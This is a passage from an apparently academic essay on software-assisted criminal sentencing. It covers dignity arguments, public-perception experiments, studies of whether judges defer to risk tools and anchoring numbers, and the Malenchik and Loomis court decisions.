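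A legal system can also keep mercy separate from sentencing. President Obama commuted Jason Hernandez's life sentence years after the court imposed it, and a president or a pardons board could do the same for someone sentenced by software. Du Bois-Pedain's conclusion that mercy does not require substantial discretion in every case supports this arrangement. But pardons are usually rare and slow, and the carer's daughter might die before anyone read the petition. A judge who could intervene on the day of sentencing would be a much better safeguard.

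### Do human judges treat offenders with more respect?

The dignity arguments compare software with a judge who listens, explains and considers mercy, but many offenders don't get such a judge. A magistrate who interrupts a defendant after thirty seconds has barely heard them, and a judge who adds two months because a defendant is foreign insults them more than any program could. However, a program might learn from past sentences to add the same two months, and the defendant would still have to serve them.

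In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines the claim that people are entitled to have a human being make important decisions about them. He notes that no jurisdiction has defined this right precisely. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he finds each possible justification for the right inadequate and suggests a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also quote Huq's remark that judges' discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects".

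The idea of a right to a human decision appears in European data protection law. Adam-Prassl (2026) is even more critical of it in *The Right to a Human Decision*. He considers several reasons for having the right, from accuracy to individual dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all of them. He would have the law focus on supporting human agency instead of protecting human decisions. In the carer's case, that might mean paying for help to understand and challenge the sentence, instead of paying a magistrate to approve it.

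These are good objections to a general right, but Huq's argument covers welfare, employment and bail as well as punishment. A benefits office can correct a wrong decision by paying the money, and it doesn't condemn the claimant. A sentence may also be "better" partly because the court listened to the offender before deciding it. If so, a right to better decisions would include some of what the dignity argument requires.

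In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) rightly argue that the flaws of human judges don't prove that software would be better. They say that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and that arguments for automation tend to overlook how complex both human and machine decision-making are. A court with bad hearings could appoint more magistrates. It could also automate fixed fines for minor offences and spend the time saved on people who might go to prison, so concern for dignity can be a reason to automate some sentences.

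An offender might also prefer to be sentenced by software. Anthony D'Amato, an American legal scholar, suggested in 1977 that law might seem more impartial to ordinary people if computers took over part of judges' work. The carer may expect prejudice from a judge, or may not want to describe months of unpaid rent to a room of strangers. Defendants already give up important protections when they plead guilty, and they can decline to speak before sentence. If the hearing exists for the carer's sake, insisting on it against the carer's considered wishes seems disrespectful.

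The choice would have to be a real one. If a human hearing meant another four months in custody, or if the program offered a discount for accepting its sentence quickly, many people would choose the program even if they didn't prefer it. The employer and the public also have an interest in how the court deals with the theft, and the carer cannot waive that interest for them.

### A judge who reads out the figure

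In the previous section, Judge Joe always imposed the sentence that ProTRACTOR recommended. Suppose he invites the carer to speak, listens for ten minutes, and then reads out "14 months". Joe can understand every word, which ProTRACTOR perhaps cannot, but the carer's words make no difference to the sentence. This may be worse than no hearing, because the carer will reasonably believe that Joe is weighing what he hears.

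Joe cannot give reasons of his own either, even if he reads out reasons the software wrote. He has the legal power to be merciful, which is worth something if he might ever use it, but by definition he never does.

Joe fully satisfies role-reversibility. He is a citizen, he could steal from an employer, and ProTRACTOR would then recommend his sentence. If that were enough to respect the carer, any human signature would suffice. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would presumably answer that Joe isn't really judging, but then a judge must form a view of the case as well as be someone who could be judged in turn.

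Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits shows how an office might produce Joes. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a tool that reads the hearing transcript and documents, then drafts a decision to approve, deny or modify a claim. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee reviews the draft and, if they agree, signs and issues it, but a referee who disagrees has to revise the draft, and the department then investigates the discrepancy.

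The claimant in Nevada would get a hearing, written reasons and a human signature. But the referee can't read much of a transcript in five minutes, and so may know the claimant's side only from the draft. If a court sentenced people this way, offenders would get all the outward signs of respect but would find it hard to tell whether anyone had thought about their cases.

### How people rate human and automated judges

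Several researchers have asked the public whether automated judges seem fair. The answers matter because people who think a court has treated them fairly are more likely to accept its decisions, but they don't directly measure whether the court has respected anyone. A charming judge who has already made up his mind may get better ratings than a conscientious but abrupt one. Psychologists have also found that people sometimes value a chance to speak even when it has little effect on the decision, so a court could improve its ratings by holding hearings that changed nothing.

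Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two large experiments in the United States. In the first, in September 2020, 1,710 people each read a short story about a man, John Smith, who was seeking a refund, applying for bail or awaiting sentence. In the sentencing story, John robs a bank and waves a gun, and a teller in poor health dies of a heart attack. He pleads guilty to manslaughter, asks for a lighter sentence, and receives the maximum of fifteen years. The researchers varied whether a judge or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether other people could tell how much each factor had counted. Participants rated how fair the procedure was from 1 to 7.

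Across the three stories, ratings were 0.47 points lower when an algorithm decided. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30, and an understandable decision raised them by 0.31. In the sentencing story, the average was about 5.0 for the judge and 4.4 for the algorithm, so participants tended to rate even the algorithm's procedure above the midpoint. The gap between judge and algorithm was larger than in the refund story, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

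The second experiment used only the bail story, with 5,086 people. The gap was 0.58 points, or about a third of a standard deviation. The averages show what a hearing added:

| Who decided on bail | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

The hearing raised the algorithm's rating, although John spoke only to a computer that transcribed his words. The researchers found no clear evidence that a hearing raised the judge's rating more. An algorithm that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision was rated about as highly as a judge who did neither. The researchers call this "algorithmic offsetting" and suggest that courts could use it to close the gap in ratings between algorithms and judges.

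That would be useful where people now get no hearing. It is less promising for sentencing, because offenders in many countries already have a right to speak, so the software should be compared with a judge who listens. The judge still does much better when both hold a hearing.

The researchers also estimated why participants preferred the judge. Beliefs about accuracy explained 29 per cent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness 27 per cent. Whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective explained 12 per cent, and whether John had a chance to put his case explained only 2 per cent. These estimates seem to count against the claim that people want a human being who understands them, but they rest on an assumption that the data cannot confirm. They also come from the bail story, which the researchers chose partly because it required less moral judgment. Understanding might matter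 more in deciding what someone deserves. Both experiments took place before chatbots became widely familiar, so people may now have different expectations of talking to a machine.

*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, by Yalcin and colleagues, reports a similar preference for human judges, based on two experiments with 1,822 people and a combined analysis of their data covering 3,039. Participants recognised that algorithms would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court before one. Their trust in algorithmic judges was especially low in emotionally complex cases, which would include many sentencing hearings.

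Few experiments have tested anyone like Judge Joe. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, did so with 1,800 Americans, half of whom read about bail and half about sentencing. The judge in the story relied entirely on expertise, combined expertise with an AI tool, or relied entirely on the tool. Participants chose words to describe the decision, such as "honesty" or "biased", and the researchers added a point for each positive word and subtracted one for each negative word. Participants also answered four questions about fairness on a scale from 1 to 5. The sentencing results were:

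| How the judge decided | Word score | Fairness, Black participants | Fairness, Hispanic participants | Fairness, white participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise only | 7.41 | 3.59 | 3.44 | 3.41 |
| Expertise and AI | 5.34 | 3.32 | 3.37 | 3.37 |
| AI only | 0.81 | 3.49 | 3.09 | 3.21 |

The word scores suggest that people see a large difference between a judge who uses a tool and one who leaves the decision to it. The fairness ratings differed much less. Across bail and sentencing, they fell from 3.44 for expertise alone to 3.35 for the combination and 3.21 for AI alone, drops of about 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations. One reason may be that three of the four fairness questions were about judges in general, and a short story about one judge is unlikely to change anyone's opinion of judges as a whole.

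Fine and colleagues' detailed results don't really support their summary's claim that Black participants saw AI-augmented decisions as fairer than other participants did. In the sentencing story, Black participants gave the judge who combined expertise with AI the lowest average rating of the three groups, by a small margin. They gave the judge who relied on AI alone the highest rating in the sentencing story but the lowest in the bail story. Some Black Americans may well hope that software would be less prejudiced than judges, but this experiment is weak evidence that they do.

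Other research suggests that people's objections depend partly on what they think machines can do. In *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, respondents found an AI decision-maker in court more acceptable if it always gave the same answer to the same facts, and if it could empathise with the people involved and understand their motives. In *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, English, Denison and Friedman (2022) asked 2,664 people in six experiments to predict decisions based on limited evidence. Participants expected computer judges to convict more often than human ones, but they also expected computers to be more likely to reward someone for suspected good behaviour. They therefore seem to have thought of the machines as decisive rather than harsh.

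People can also prefer one kind of decision-maker but react better to the decisions of another. *Ruled by robots* (2024) reports an online experiment in which more than 60 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human for redistributing money between them. Fear of bias did not explain the preference. Yet participants viewed the decisions made by humans more favourably. An offender could likewise choose to be sentenced by a program and still resent the sentence.

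Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, like Fine and colleagues, recruited members of the public, not people whom a court had sentenced. Their participants imagined John's position or evaluated a judge as outsiders. Someone facing fifteen years in prison might care much more about being understood, or might care only about the length of the sentence. Researchers can survey such people, as Burdziej, Guzik and Pilitowski did for a 2019 article on how fairly human courts had treated criminal defendants in Poland. Researchers could run a similar survey in Sabah and Sarawak, asking offenders whether they had known what the program recommended and whether they thought the magistrate had listened to them.

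## Do judges still decide for themselves once they have seen a recommendation?

Many critics of sentencing software fear that judges will come to follow every recommendation. People who want courts to use the software often fear the opposite, that judges will ignore it and sentence as they always have. A judge could also follow it for some offenders and ignore it for others.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mainly reviewed English-language research published between 2010 and 2025. They conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, that judges often override them, and that nothing so far suggests judges rely on them too heavily. One meta-analysis they cite, by Viljoen and colleagues, pooled 22 studies and found small reductions in the use of custody, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

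The good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all of them American, and these tools give a score or a risk category rather than a recommended sentence length. The review's conclusion therefore applies much better to COMPAS than to the program in Kota Kinabalu.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

As with the English pre-sentence reports, a high rate of agreement does not prove deference, because judges may have reached the same decision independently. Suppose that a tool recommends either prison or a community sentence in 100 theft cases in each of two courts:

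| | Cases where judges would agree without seeing the recommendation | Cases where they agree after seeing it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court A | 88 | 90 | 2 |
| Court B | 40 | 60 | 20 |

The recommendation had far more influence on judges in Court B than in Court A, although the agreement rate was 60 per cent in Court B and 90 per cent in Court A. Agreement rates alone are therefore a misleading measure of how much judges defer to the tool. Before they saw its recommendation, the judges in Court B disagreed with it in most cases.

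Even the difference is only the minimum number of sentences the tool changed. If the recommendation persuaded seven judges in Court A to agree and irritated five others into disagreeing, the difference would still be 2, although the tool had changed twelve sentences.

To measure how much recommendations influence judges, researchers need some cases in which the software produced a recommendation but the judge did not see it. Ideally, they choose those cases at random. If a court will not allow that, they can compare nearly identical offenders who received different recommendations.

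Agreement is an even worse measure when the software proposes a prison term, because a judge who moves only part of the way towards that term counts as disagreeing.

### Virginia's tick box

Virginia was the first American state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines so that low-risk drug and property offenders could avoid prison, according to *Judging Risk*, a study of how Virginia judges use the tool. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac measured the tool's effect on sentences.

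The state had abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free prison beds for violent offenders, it set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Its sentencing commission designed a points system for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences and introduced it statewide in July 2002. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up the points. In the version that Stevenson and Doleac studied, being under 30 added 13 points, more than the 9 added for five or more earlier terms in custody.

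If the total fell below a cutoff, the judge's cover sheet had a tick in a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", printed just under the usual guideline range. For an offender facing more than 12 months, the alternative could be probation or a shorter jail term. The judge could ignore the tick without explaining why.

In a working paper with the same title, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report that judges followed 44 per cent of these recommendations and gave an alternative punishment to 16 per cent of the offenders without a tick. The 28-percentage-point gap exaggerates the tool's influence, because offenders with low scores tended to have shorter records and judges would have treated many of them more leniently anyway.

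Stevenson and Doleac therefore compared offenders who scored just below the cutoff with those just above it. A point or two reflects little difference between people, but it determines whether the box is ticked. They found no sudden change at the cutoff in the offenders' age, race, recent convictions or guideline sentence, but offenders just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) puts the difference in sentence length at about 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months. The margin of error runs from a few days to more than three months.

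So the tick influenced some sentences, but most offenders near the cutoff who received an alternative punishment would probably have received one without it.

The tool did not achieve what the legislature wanted. To estimate its overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible offenders before and after 2002, using changes among ineligible offenders to account for other trends. Eligible offenders became 1 percentage point more likely to go to jail or prison, their sentences grew by about 4 per cent, and the share convicted of a new felony within three years rose by 0.8 points. All three changes could be due to chance. Judges seem to have become more lenient towards offenders with a tick and harsher towards those without one. The commission had not meant an empty box to affect the sentence, but judges apparently took it as a warning.

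Something similar happened with a separate tool for sex offenders, which could only raise the top of the guideline range. Sentences for rape fell by about 24 per cent after it was introduced, according to the 2019 working paper. Several judges offered an explanation in interviews: a low score protects a judge who wants to be lenient, because the judge can point to it if the offender commits another crime. If that is right, the score made it safer for these judges to act on their own views rather than replacing those views. The estimate is less secure than those for drug and property offenders because there were few rape cases.

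### Why Virginia's judges departed from the tool

Age explains many of the departures. Among offenders with the same score, guideline sentence and judge, those under 23 received sentences about 23 per cent shorter than older offenders, according to the *Online Appendix*. Youth was one of the strongest predictors of reoffending in the formula, but judges have long treated it as a reason to blame an offender less. In the working paper's simulation, following the tool strictly would have raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders, but the actual rise was 4 points.

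The judges seem to have been deciding for themselves, and for a respectable reason. This also helps explain why reoffending did not fall, since they were setting aside much of what made the score predictive. Stevenson and Doleac conclude in their published article that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. Whether the judges were wrong to depart from the tool depends on how one weighs those two effects, which more data about reoffending cannot settle.

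The judges may not have lost much accuracy either. Given one offender who reoffended and one who did not, Virginia's tool gave the reoffender the higher score about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with far more information, which reached 59 per cent.

Judges sometimes departed from recommendations for more practical reasons. In research that Stevenson and Doleac cite, judges were more likely to spare low-risk offenders from custody where the county offered alternatives such as mental health treatment. In a statewide survey, about half the judges said they always or almost always considered the score, while 38 per cent relied mainly on their own experience.

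Judges in Virginia appeared to use the scores less over time. The lawyer in the first Malaysian cases expected the opposite, that junior magistrates would defer more as they got used to the program. Virginia's experience suggests that deference doesn't always grow with familiarity, but a ticked box gives a judge much less help than a proposed sentence, so judges are less likely to become dependent on it.

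Part of the tool's measured effect on judges may be an effect on plea bargains. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors could see the tool's score while they negotiated. When the two sides had agreed on a sentence, the judge could only accept the agreement or pass the case to a colleague.

### Pennsylvania's unread box

The strongest support for the fear that judges will ignore the software comes from Pennsylvania. The legislature ordered a risk tool in 2010, and courts received it in July 2020 after years of public opposition. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 officials about the tool, including 15 judges from five counties. Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted it, and neither could remember it affecting a decision.

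The tool gives each offender between 0 and 18 points. Someone under 21 gets 5 for age, for example, and someone over 49 gets none. An early version showed judges the score and a chart comparing the offender with others. The state's sentencing commission removed both after more than a hundred people and organisations testified, most of them against the tool. The final version prints "Additional Information" on the sentencing form if the offender is low-risk or high-risk and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" is meant to prompt the judge to order a pre-sentence report, which might show that the offender is a good candidate for an alternative to prison.

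The judges most often told Pruss that they ignored the tool because it didn't help them. Some already ordered a report after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never, and none wanted to change. Nearly half thought the reports contained little they couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might have to spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep anyone there for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

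Other judges barely knew the tool existed. Several asked Pruss to show them where it appeared on the form. One didn't believe the county had a risk tool for sentencing and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it.

The judges also objected on principle, usually later in the conversation. About half worried that a formula would hide the humanity of the person in front of them. Some expected racial bias, and many thought experienced judges would do better without the tool. One said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Nine said that judges dislike being told what to do, but each thought this applied to other judges. Seven considered their own sentencing better than their colleagues'.

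Pruss blames the tool's failure on the way the organisations involved designed, publicised and introduced it, and argues that distrust of algorithms was not the main reason. Most of the judges wanted more data, and some praised a more detailed risk assessment that their county's probation officers already used.

Interviews are a weak way to find out what influences judges, because a judge proud of being independent may not notice an influence or may not admit to it. Pruss also discloses that she campaigns against such technology. But the commission's own figures support her, since judges ordered reports about as often after the tool arrived as before. The 15 judges who agreed to talk, out of 86 she approached, probably also knew more about the tool than most.

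This tool did not propose a sentence length, so the Pennsylvania judges could not have deferred to it on that. They ignored its advice to ask for more paperwork, but a specific recommendation, such as 14 months, might be harder to ignore.

### Following the tool for some defendants and not others

Judges who don't defer to a tool can still treat people unequally by following it selectively. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan tested this in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2020), an experiment in which 340 American judges read about a man convicted of a drug offence. The researchers randomly varied whether he was fairly poor or fairly well off, and whether the file included a risk assessment.

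| | Judges who would imprison the poorer defendant | Judges who would imprison the richer defendant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk assessment | 46% | 60% |
| With a risk assessment | 61% | 44% |

The assessment changed each defendant's likelihood of prison by about 15 percentage points, but in opposite directions, so averaging the two together would have shown almost no effect. Without the assessment, judges may have thought that poverty reduced the man's blame and that a richer man had less excuse. The assessment drew their attention to future crime, and poverty then looked like a sign of risk. This is a clear example of what Pruss elsewhere calls domain distortion, since the risk information seems to have changed which question the judges were answering. However, they were sentencing an invented man on paper, and a defence lawyer in a real hearing could have argued about what his poverty meant.

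Real cases partly support the same worry. In Virginia, Black offenders received sentences about an eighth longer than other offenders with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool had widened racial gaps across the state, because judges had already sentenced Black defendants more harshly. The gap did grow among the judges who responded most to the tool, but this result is less certain because it comes from a smaller group. Pruss describes a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges rejected recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool's designers had hoped for more releases, but the total number of releases did not rise.

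Virginia judges use their right to depart from a recommendation in ways that protect young offenders but harm some Black offenders, and the same judge may do both.

### A randomised trial, but of bail

The strongest test of whether judges change their decisions comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, but it concerns bail rather than sentencing. A bail judge mainly has to predict whether an unconvicted defendant will return for trial and stay out of trouble. The judge does not have to decide how much blame the defendant deserves, so a risk score covers much more of the decision than it would in sentencing.

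Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report the trial's preliminary results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Court staff calculated Public Safety Assessment scores in every case. They gave the judge the scores and a recommendation, either to require cash bail or to release the person on a signed promise to return, only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not choose the numbers, so the assignment was effectively random. Across 1,891 cases, Imai and colleagues found that the recommendation had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

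Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, followed up the trial and published the counts from which these percentages come:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, where the tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail, where the tool recommended release on a promise | 14.9% | 11.4% |
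| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

An agreement rate of 75.5 per cent might suggest a judge who usually does what the software recommends. The trial shows that the judge would have agreed in about 70 per cent of cases without seeing it, so the recommendation accounts for less than 6 points. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70 per cent as the rate when the judge saw the recommendation, but in the published counts that is the rate when it was hidden.)

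Seeing the recommendations also influenced some judges' decisions, although the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed. People for whom the tool recommended cash bail were about 8 percentage points more likely to have to pay it when the judge could see the recommendation. This difference matters to them because someone who cannot pay may stay in jail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following it in every case would have made them worse, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would not have reoffended. A large language model also did worse than the judge. That test covered only one model and predictions about bail, and it did not measure how a judge would respond to a model's advice.

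The effects of risk tools on bail decisions can also fade quickly. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (2025), Sloan, Naufal and Caspers studied a large Texas county that introduced one overnight. Release without a cash payment rose by 6.5 per cent and detention before trial fell by 8.5 per cent, but neither change lasted more than two months.

Some judges override tools much better than others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which some judges made better predictions than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to detain people with an address in another state, which was a poor predictor of behavior on release. A court that tells judges to use their own judgment will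 get both good and bad overrides.

Judges who reject a software recommendation may still be following someone else's. In research from 1975 that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, bail judges said they weighed many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on what the prosecutor recommended. If a judge in Dane County rejected the tool's recommendation because the prosecutor had asked for something different, the rejection would lower the agreement rate and look like independence.

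### Dice and prison sentences

Experiments with risk predictions tend to find small effects. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Experiments that give lawyers a sentence length in months find larger effects.

The psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack ran the best-known of these experiments in Germany and published them as *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006). In the first, judges and prosecutors read a rape case and imagined a journalist phoning to ask whether the sentence would be higher or lower than a given figure, which was one year for some and three for others. In the second, lawyers read a shoplifting case with a prosecutor's demand that the researchers said they had chosen at random. In the third, the lawyers, most of them junior, set the demand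 themselves by throwing a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded so that the total was always 3 or 9.

One can measure the pull of a number by comparing how far the sentences moved with how far the number moved:

pull = (average sentence after the high number − average sentence after the low number) / (high number − low number)

A pull of 0 means lawyers ignored the number, and a pull of 1 means their sentences changed by as much as the number did.

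| Where the number came from | Low and high numbers (months) | Average sentences (months) | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| A journalist's question | 12 and 36 | 25.4 and 33.4 | 0.33 |
| A random prosecution demand | 3 and 9 | 4.0 and 6.05 | 0.34 |
| Loaded dice | 3 and 9 | 5.3 and 7.8 | 0.42 |

Suppose the company that makes the software updates its formula, and the recommended sentence for the carer rises from 14 months to 20. If the judge's sentence rises by a third of that increase, the carer would serve two more months. The judge would still be departing from the recommendation, and would probably not feel influenced by it.

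The numbers influenced even experienced lawyers. In a fourth experiment, participants who had seen a high number recognised arguments against the defendant more readily. This suggests that the number affected which parts of the case came to mind, so telling judges to ignore it may not be enough.

Each of the first three experiments had only about 40 to 50 participants, who read a short file and did not sentence a real defendant. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several other experiments that found anchoring among judges or jurors. The figure the federal guidelines produce also seems to have a similar effect in real cases.

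Moving towards a program's recommendation is less clearly a mistake than moving towards a dice throw. A dice throw contains no information about what a shoplifter deserves, so any movement towards it is an error. A good program's recommendation may contain useful information, such as what other courts have done. Judges who don't know what sentences similar cases received, like some of those in Slovenia, would be right to move some way towards a sensible figure. To find out whether judges are thinking or merely anchoring, a researcher would have to show them some recommendations that were plainly too high or too low. Judges who checked the figure against the case would move much less towards the bad recommendations than towards the good ones.

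### What happens when software proposes the sentence?

Judges in the field studies seemed to defer to recommendations rarely, but participants in the laboratory studies seemed to find it hard to avoid being influenced. The kind of advice may explain much of the difference. Pennsylvania's judges had to find two words on a crowded form and work out what to do about them. Virginia's judges saw a tick but had to choose the alternative punishment themselves. The German lawyers saw a number in the same units as the sentence just before they chose the sentence.

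The Malaysian software is much closer to the German experiments than to either American tool, because it recommends a specific number of months to the magistrate. Judges followed it in only a third of the cases that the Khazanah Research Institute examined. We cannot tell how many of those judges would have chosen the same sentence anyway, or how much the software influenced the sentences in the other two thirds, because there are no comparison cases in which the judge did not see its recommendation.

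A language model might influence judges more than a bare number does, because it can give reasons. If a high number makes it easier to think of arguments for severity, a page of fluent arguments for 14 months should do so even more. The judge would have to think of the case for 9 months without the same help. But a judge can also check written reasons. A judge who read that the carer had shown no remorse, and had just heard the apology, would have reason to distrust the recommended sentence. We cannot learn from experiments with risk scores which effect would be stronger. A useful test would give judges the same case files with no recommendation, a number alone, or a number with a model's reasons, and would include mistakes in some of the reasons.

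## What does the law require of the human judge?

When American courts first considered risk scores at sentencing, they allowed judges to use them as long as the judge still decided the sentence. Legislatures and international bodies have since written similar conditions into rules for AI in courts. Some of these rules require only that a person take part, while others require the judge to give reasons that an appeal court can check. The difference matters most when a judge is free to reject the software's recommendations but never does.

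### *Malenchik v. State*

Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty in Indiana to receiving stolen property and admitted that he was a habitual offender. Before sentencing, the probation department scored him 41 on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a risk assessment tool, which put him in the high-risk group. A second test showed a high probability that he was dependent on alcohol or drugs. The judge mentioned both results at the hearing and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

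In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court upheld Malenchik's sentence and held that assessment scores "do not replace but may inform" the judge's decision. A judge cannot count a score as an aggravating or mitigating fact, or use it to set the overall length of a sentence. But the judge may use it to decide how the offender serves the sentence, including whether to suspend part of it and what treatment to order, and the court encouraged this use.

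One of its reasons was a version of the input problem. To complete the LSI-R, a probation officer has to rate the offender's attitudes, family situation and use of free time, among other things. A judge who has heard the evidence may see these differently, so treating the score as an aggravating fact would let the officer decide part of the case. The tool's manual also warns that it was not designed to help establish a just penalty.

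The rule applies to low scores too. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) summarises an appeal decided the same day as *Malenchik*, in which a man guilty of child molesting argued that his relatively low score should have counted in his favour. Under *Malenchik*, the score could not count as a mitigating fact.

The length of a sentence is hard to separate from the way an offender serves it. Malenchik would still have had a six-year sentence if the judge had suspended none of it, but he could have spent up to two more years in prison. A score that affects how much of a sentence the judge suspends therefore affects how long the offender spends in prison.

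The court was satisfied that the scores had not determined the sentence, because the judge had given other reasons, including Malenchik's record, his dishonesty and the fact that he was already on probation. But an appeal court usually has only the judge's words to go on. In this case the transcript lacked punctuation at an important point, and the court admitted that it could not tell whether the judge had called the risk high because of the tests.

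### *State v. Loomis*

Six years later, Wisconsin's highest court faced a harder case, because the company behind COMPAS keeps its formula secret. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the trial court dismissed the other charges but could still consider them at sentencing.

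COMPAS rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales. The pre-sentence report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores were factors in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

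Loomis argued that this use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair legal procedure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three of his claims in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Loomis first claimed that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check its accuracy without the formula. The court replied that he could check the 21 answers about his past listed in the report, and could argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong. This answers only part of his claim, because Loomis could confirm that he had twelve earlier arrests but not whether the program gave them too much weight.

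He also claimed a right to an individual sentence, since the score describes how a group of similar people behaved. The court agreed that a sentence determined by the score alone might raise a due process problem. But it thought the score, as one factor among several, gave the judge more information about the offender.

Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS considered his gender. The two sides disagreed about how it did so, because the method was secret. The court held that considering gender made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender in sentencing him. The court did not decide whether COMPAS violated the separate constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because Loomis had not argued that it did.

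The court did limit what judges may do with the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. And any pre-sentence report that includes COMPAS scores must list these limits and warn the judge that:

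- the company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- COMPAS compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population;
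- its developers intended it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The court expected officials to update these warnings as new research appeared.

Judges will find the limits hard to apply. They may consider the score when deciding whether community supervision would be safe, but not when deciding whether to send someone to prison. For an offender like Loomis, these are almost the same question, because a judge who rejects supervision will choose prison. Judges also learn from the warnings that a score may be unreliable, but not by how much. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate the risk posed by minority offenders cannot know whether to treat a Black defendant's 8 as a 7 or as a 4.

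The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge later said that without COMPAS "the sentence would have been exactly the same". It concluded that he had given the scores "little or no weight". The judge may have been right, but people are bad at identifying what influenced them, and the German lawyers who threw loaded dice would probably have said the same. Loomis's lawyer also accepted that he would not have challenged an identical sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. A judge who follows a score but cites only the offender's record is therefore much safer from appeal than one who discusses the score.

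Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS along with other factors but may not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson, also writing separately, wanted judges to explain the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance whenever they consider it. She added that the court itself had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and received few answers, yet the majority had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. Trial judges still have to decide how much weight the scores deserve.

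The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017. Neither his case nor Malenchik's involved software that proposes a number of months. Indiana's rule would seem to bar a judge from using such a proposal to set the length of a sentence, but an Indiana judge might argue that the rule covers only tools designed to measure risk. *Booker* doesn't resolve this question, because it concerned the jury's role. Malaysia's High Court didn't answer the constitutional objection raised there.

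### Requiring a human to be involved

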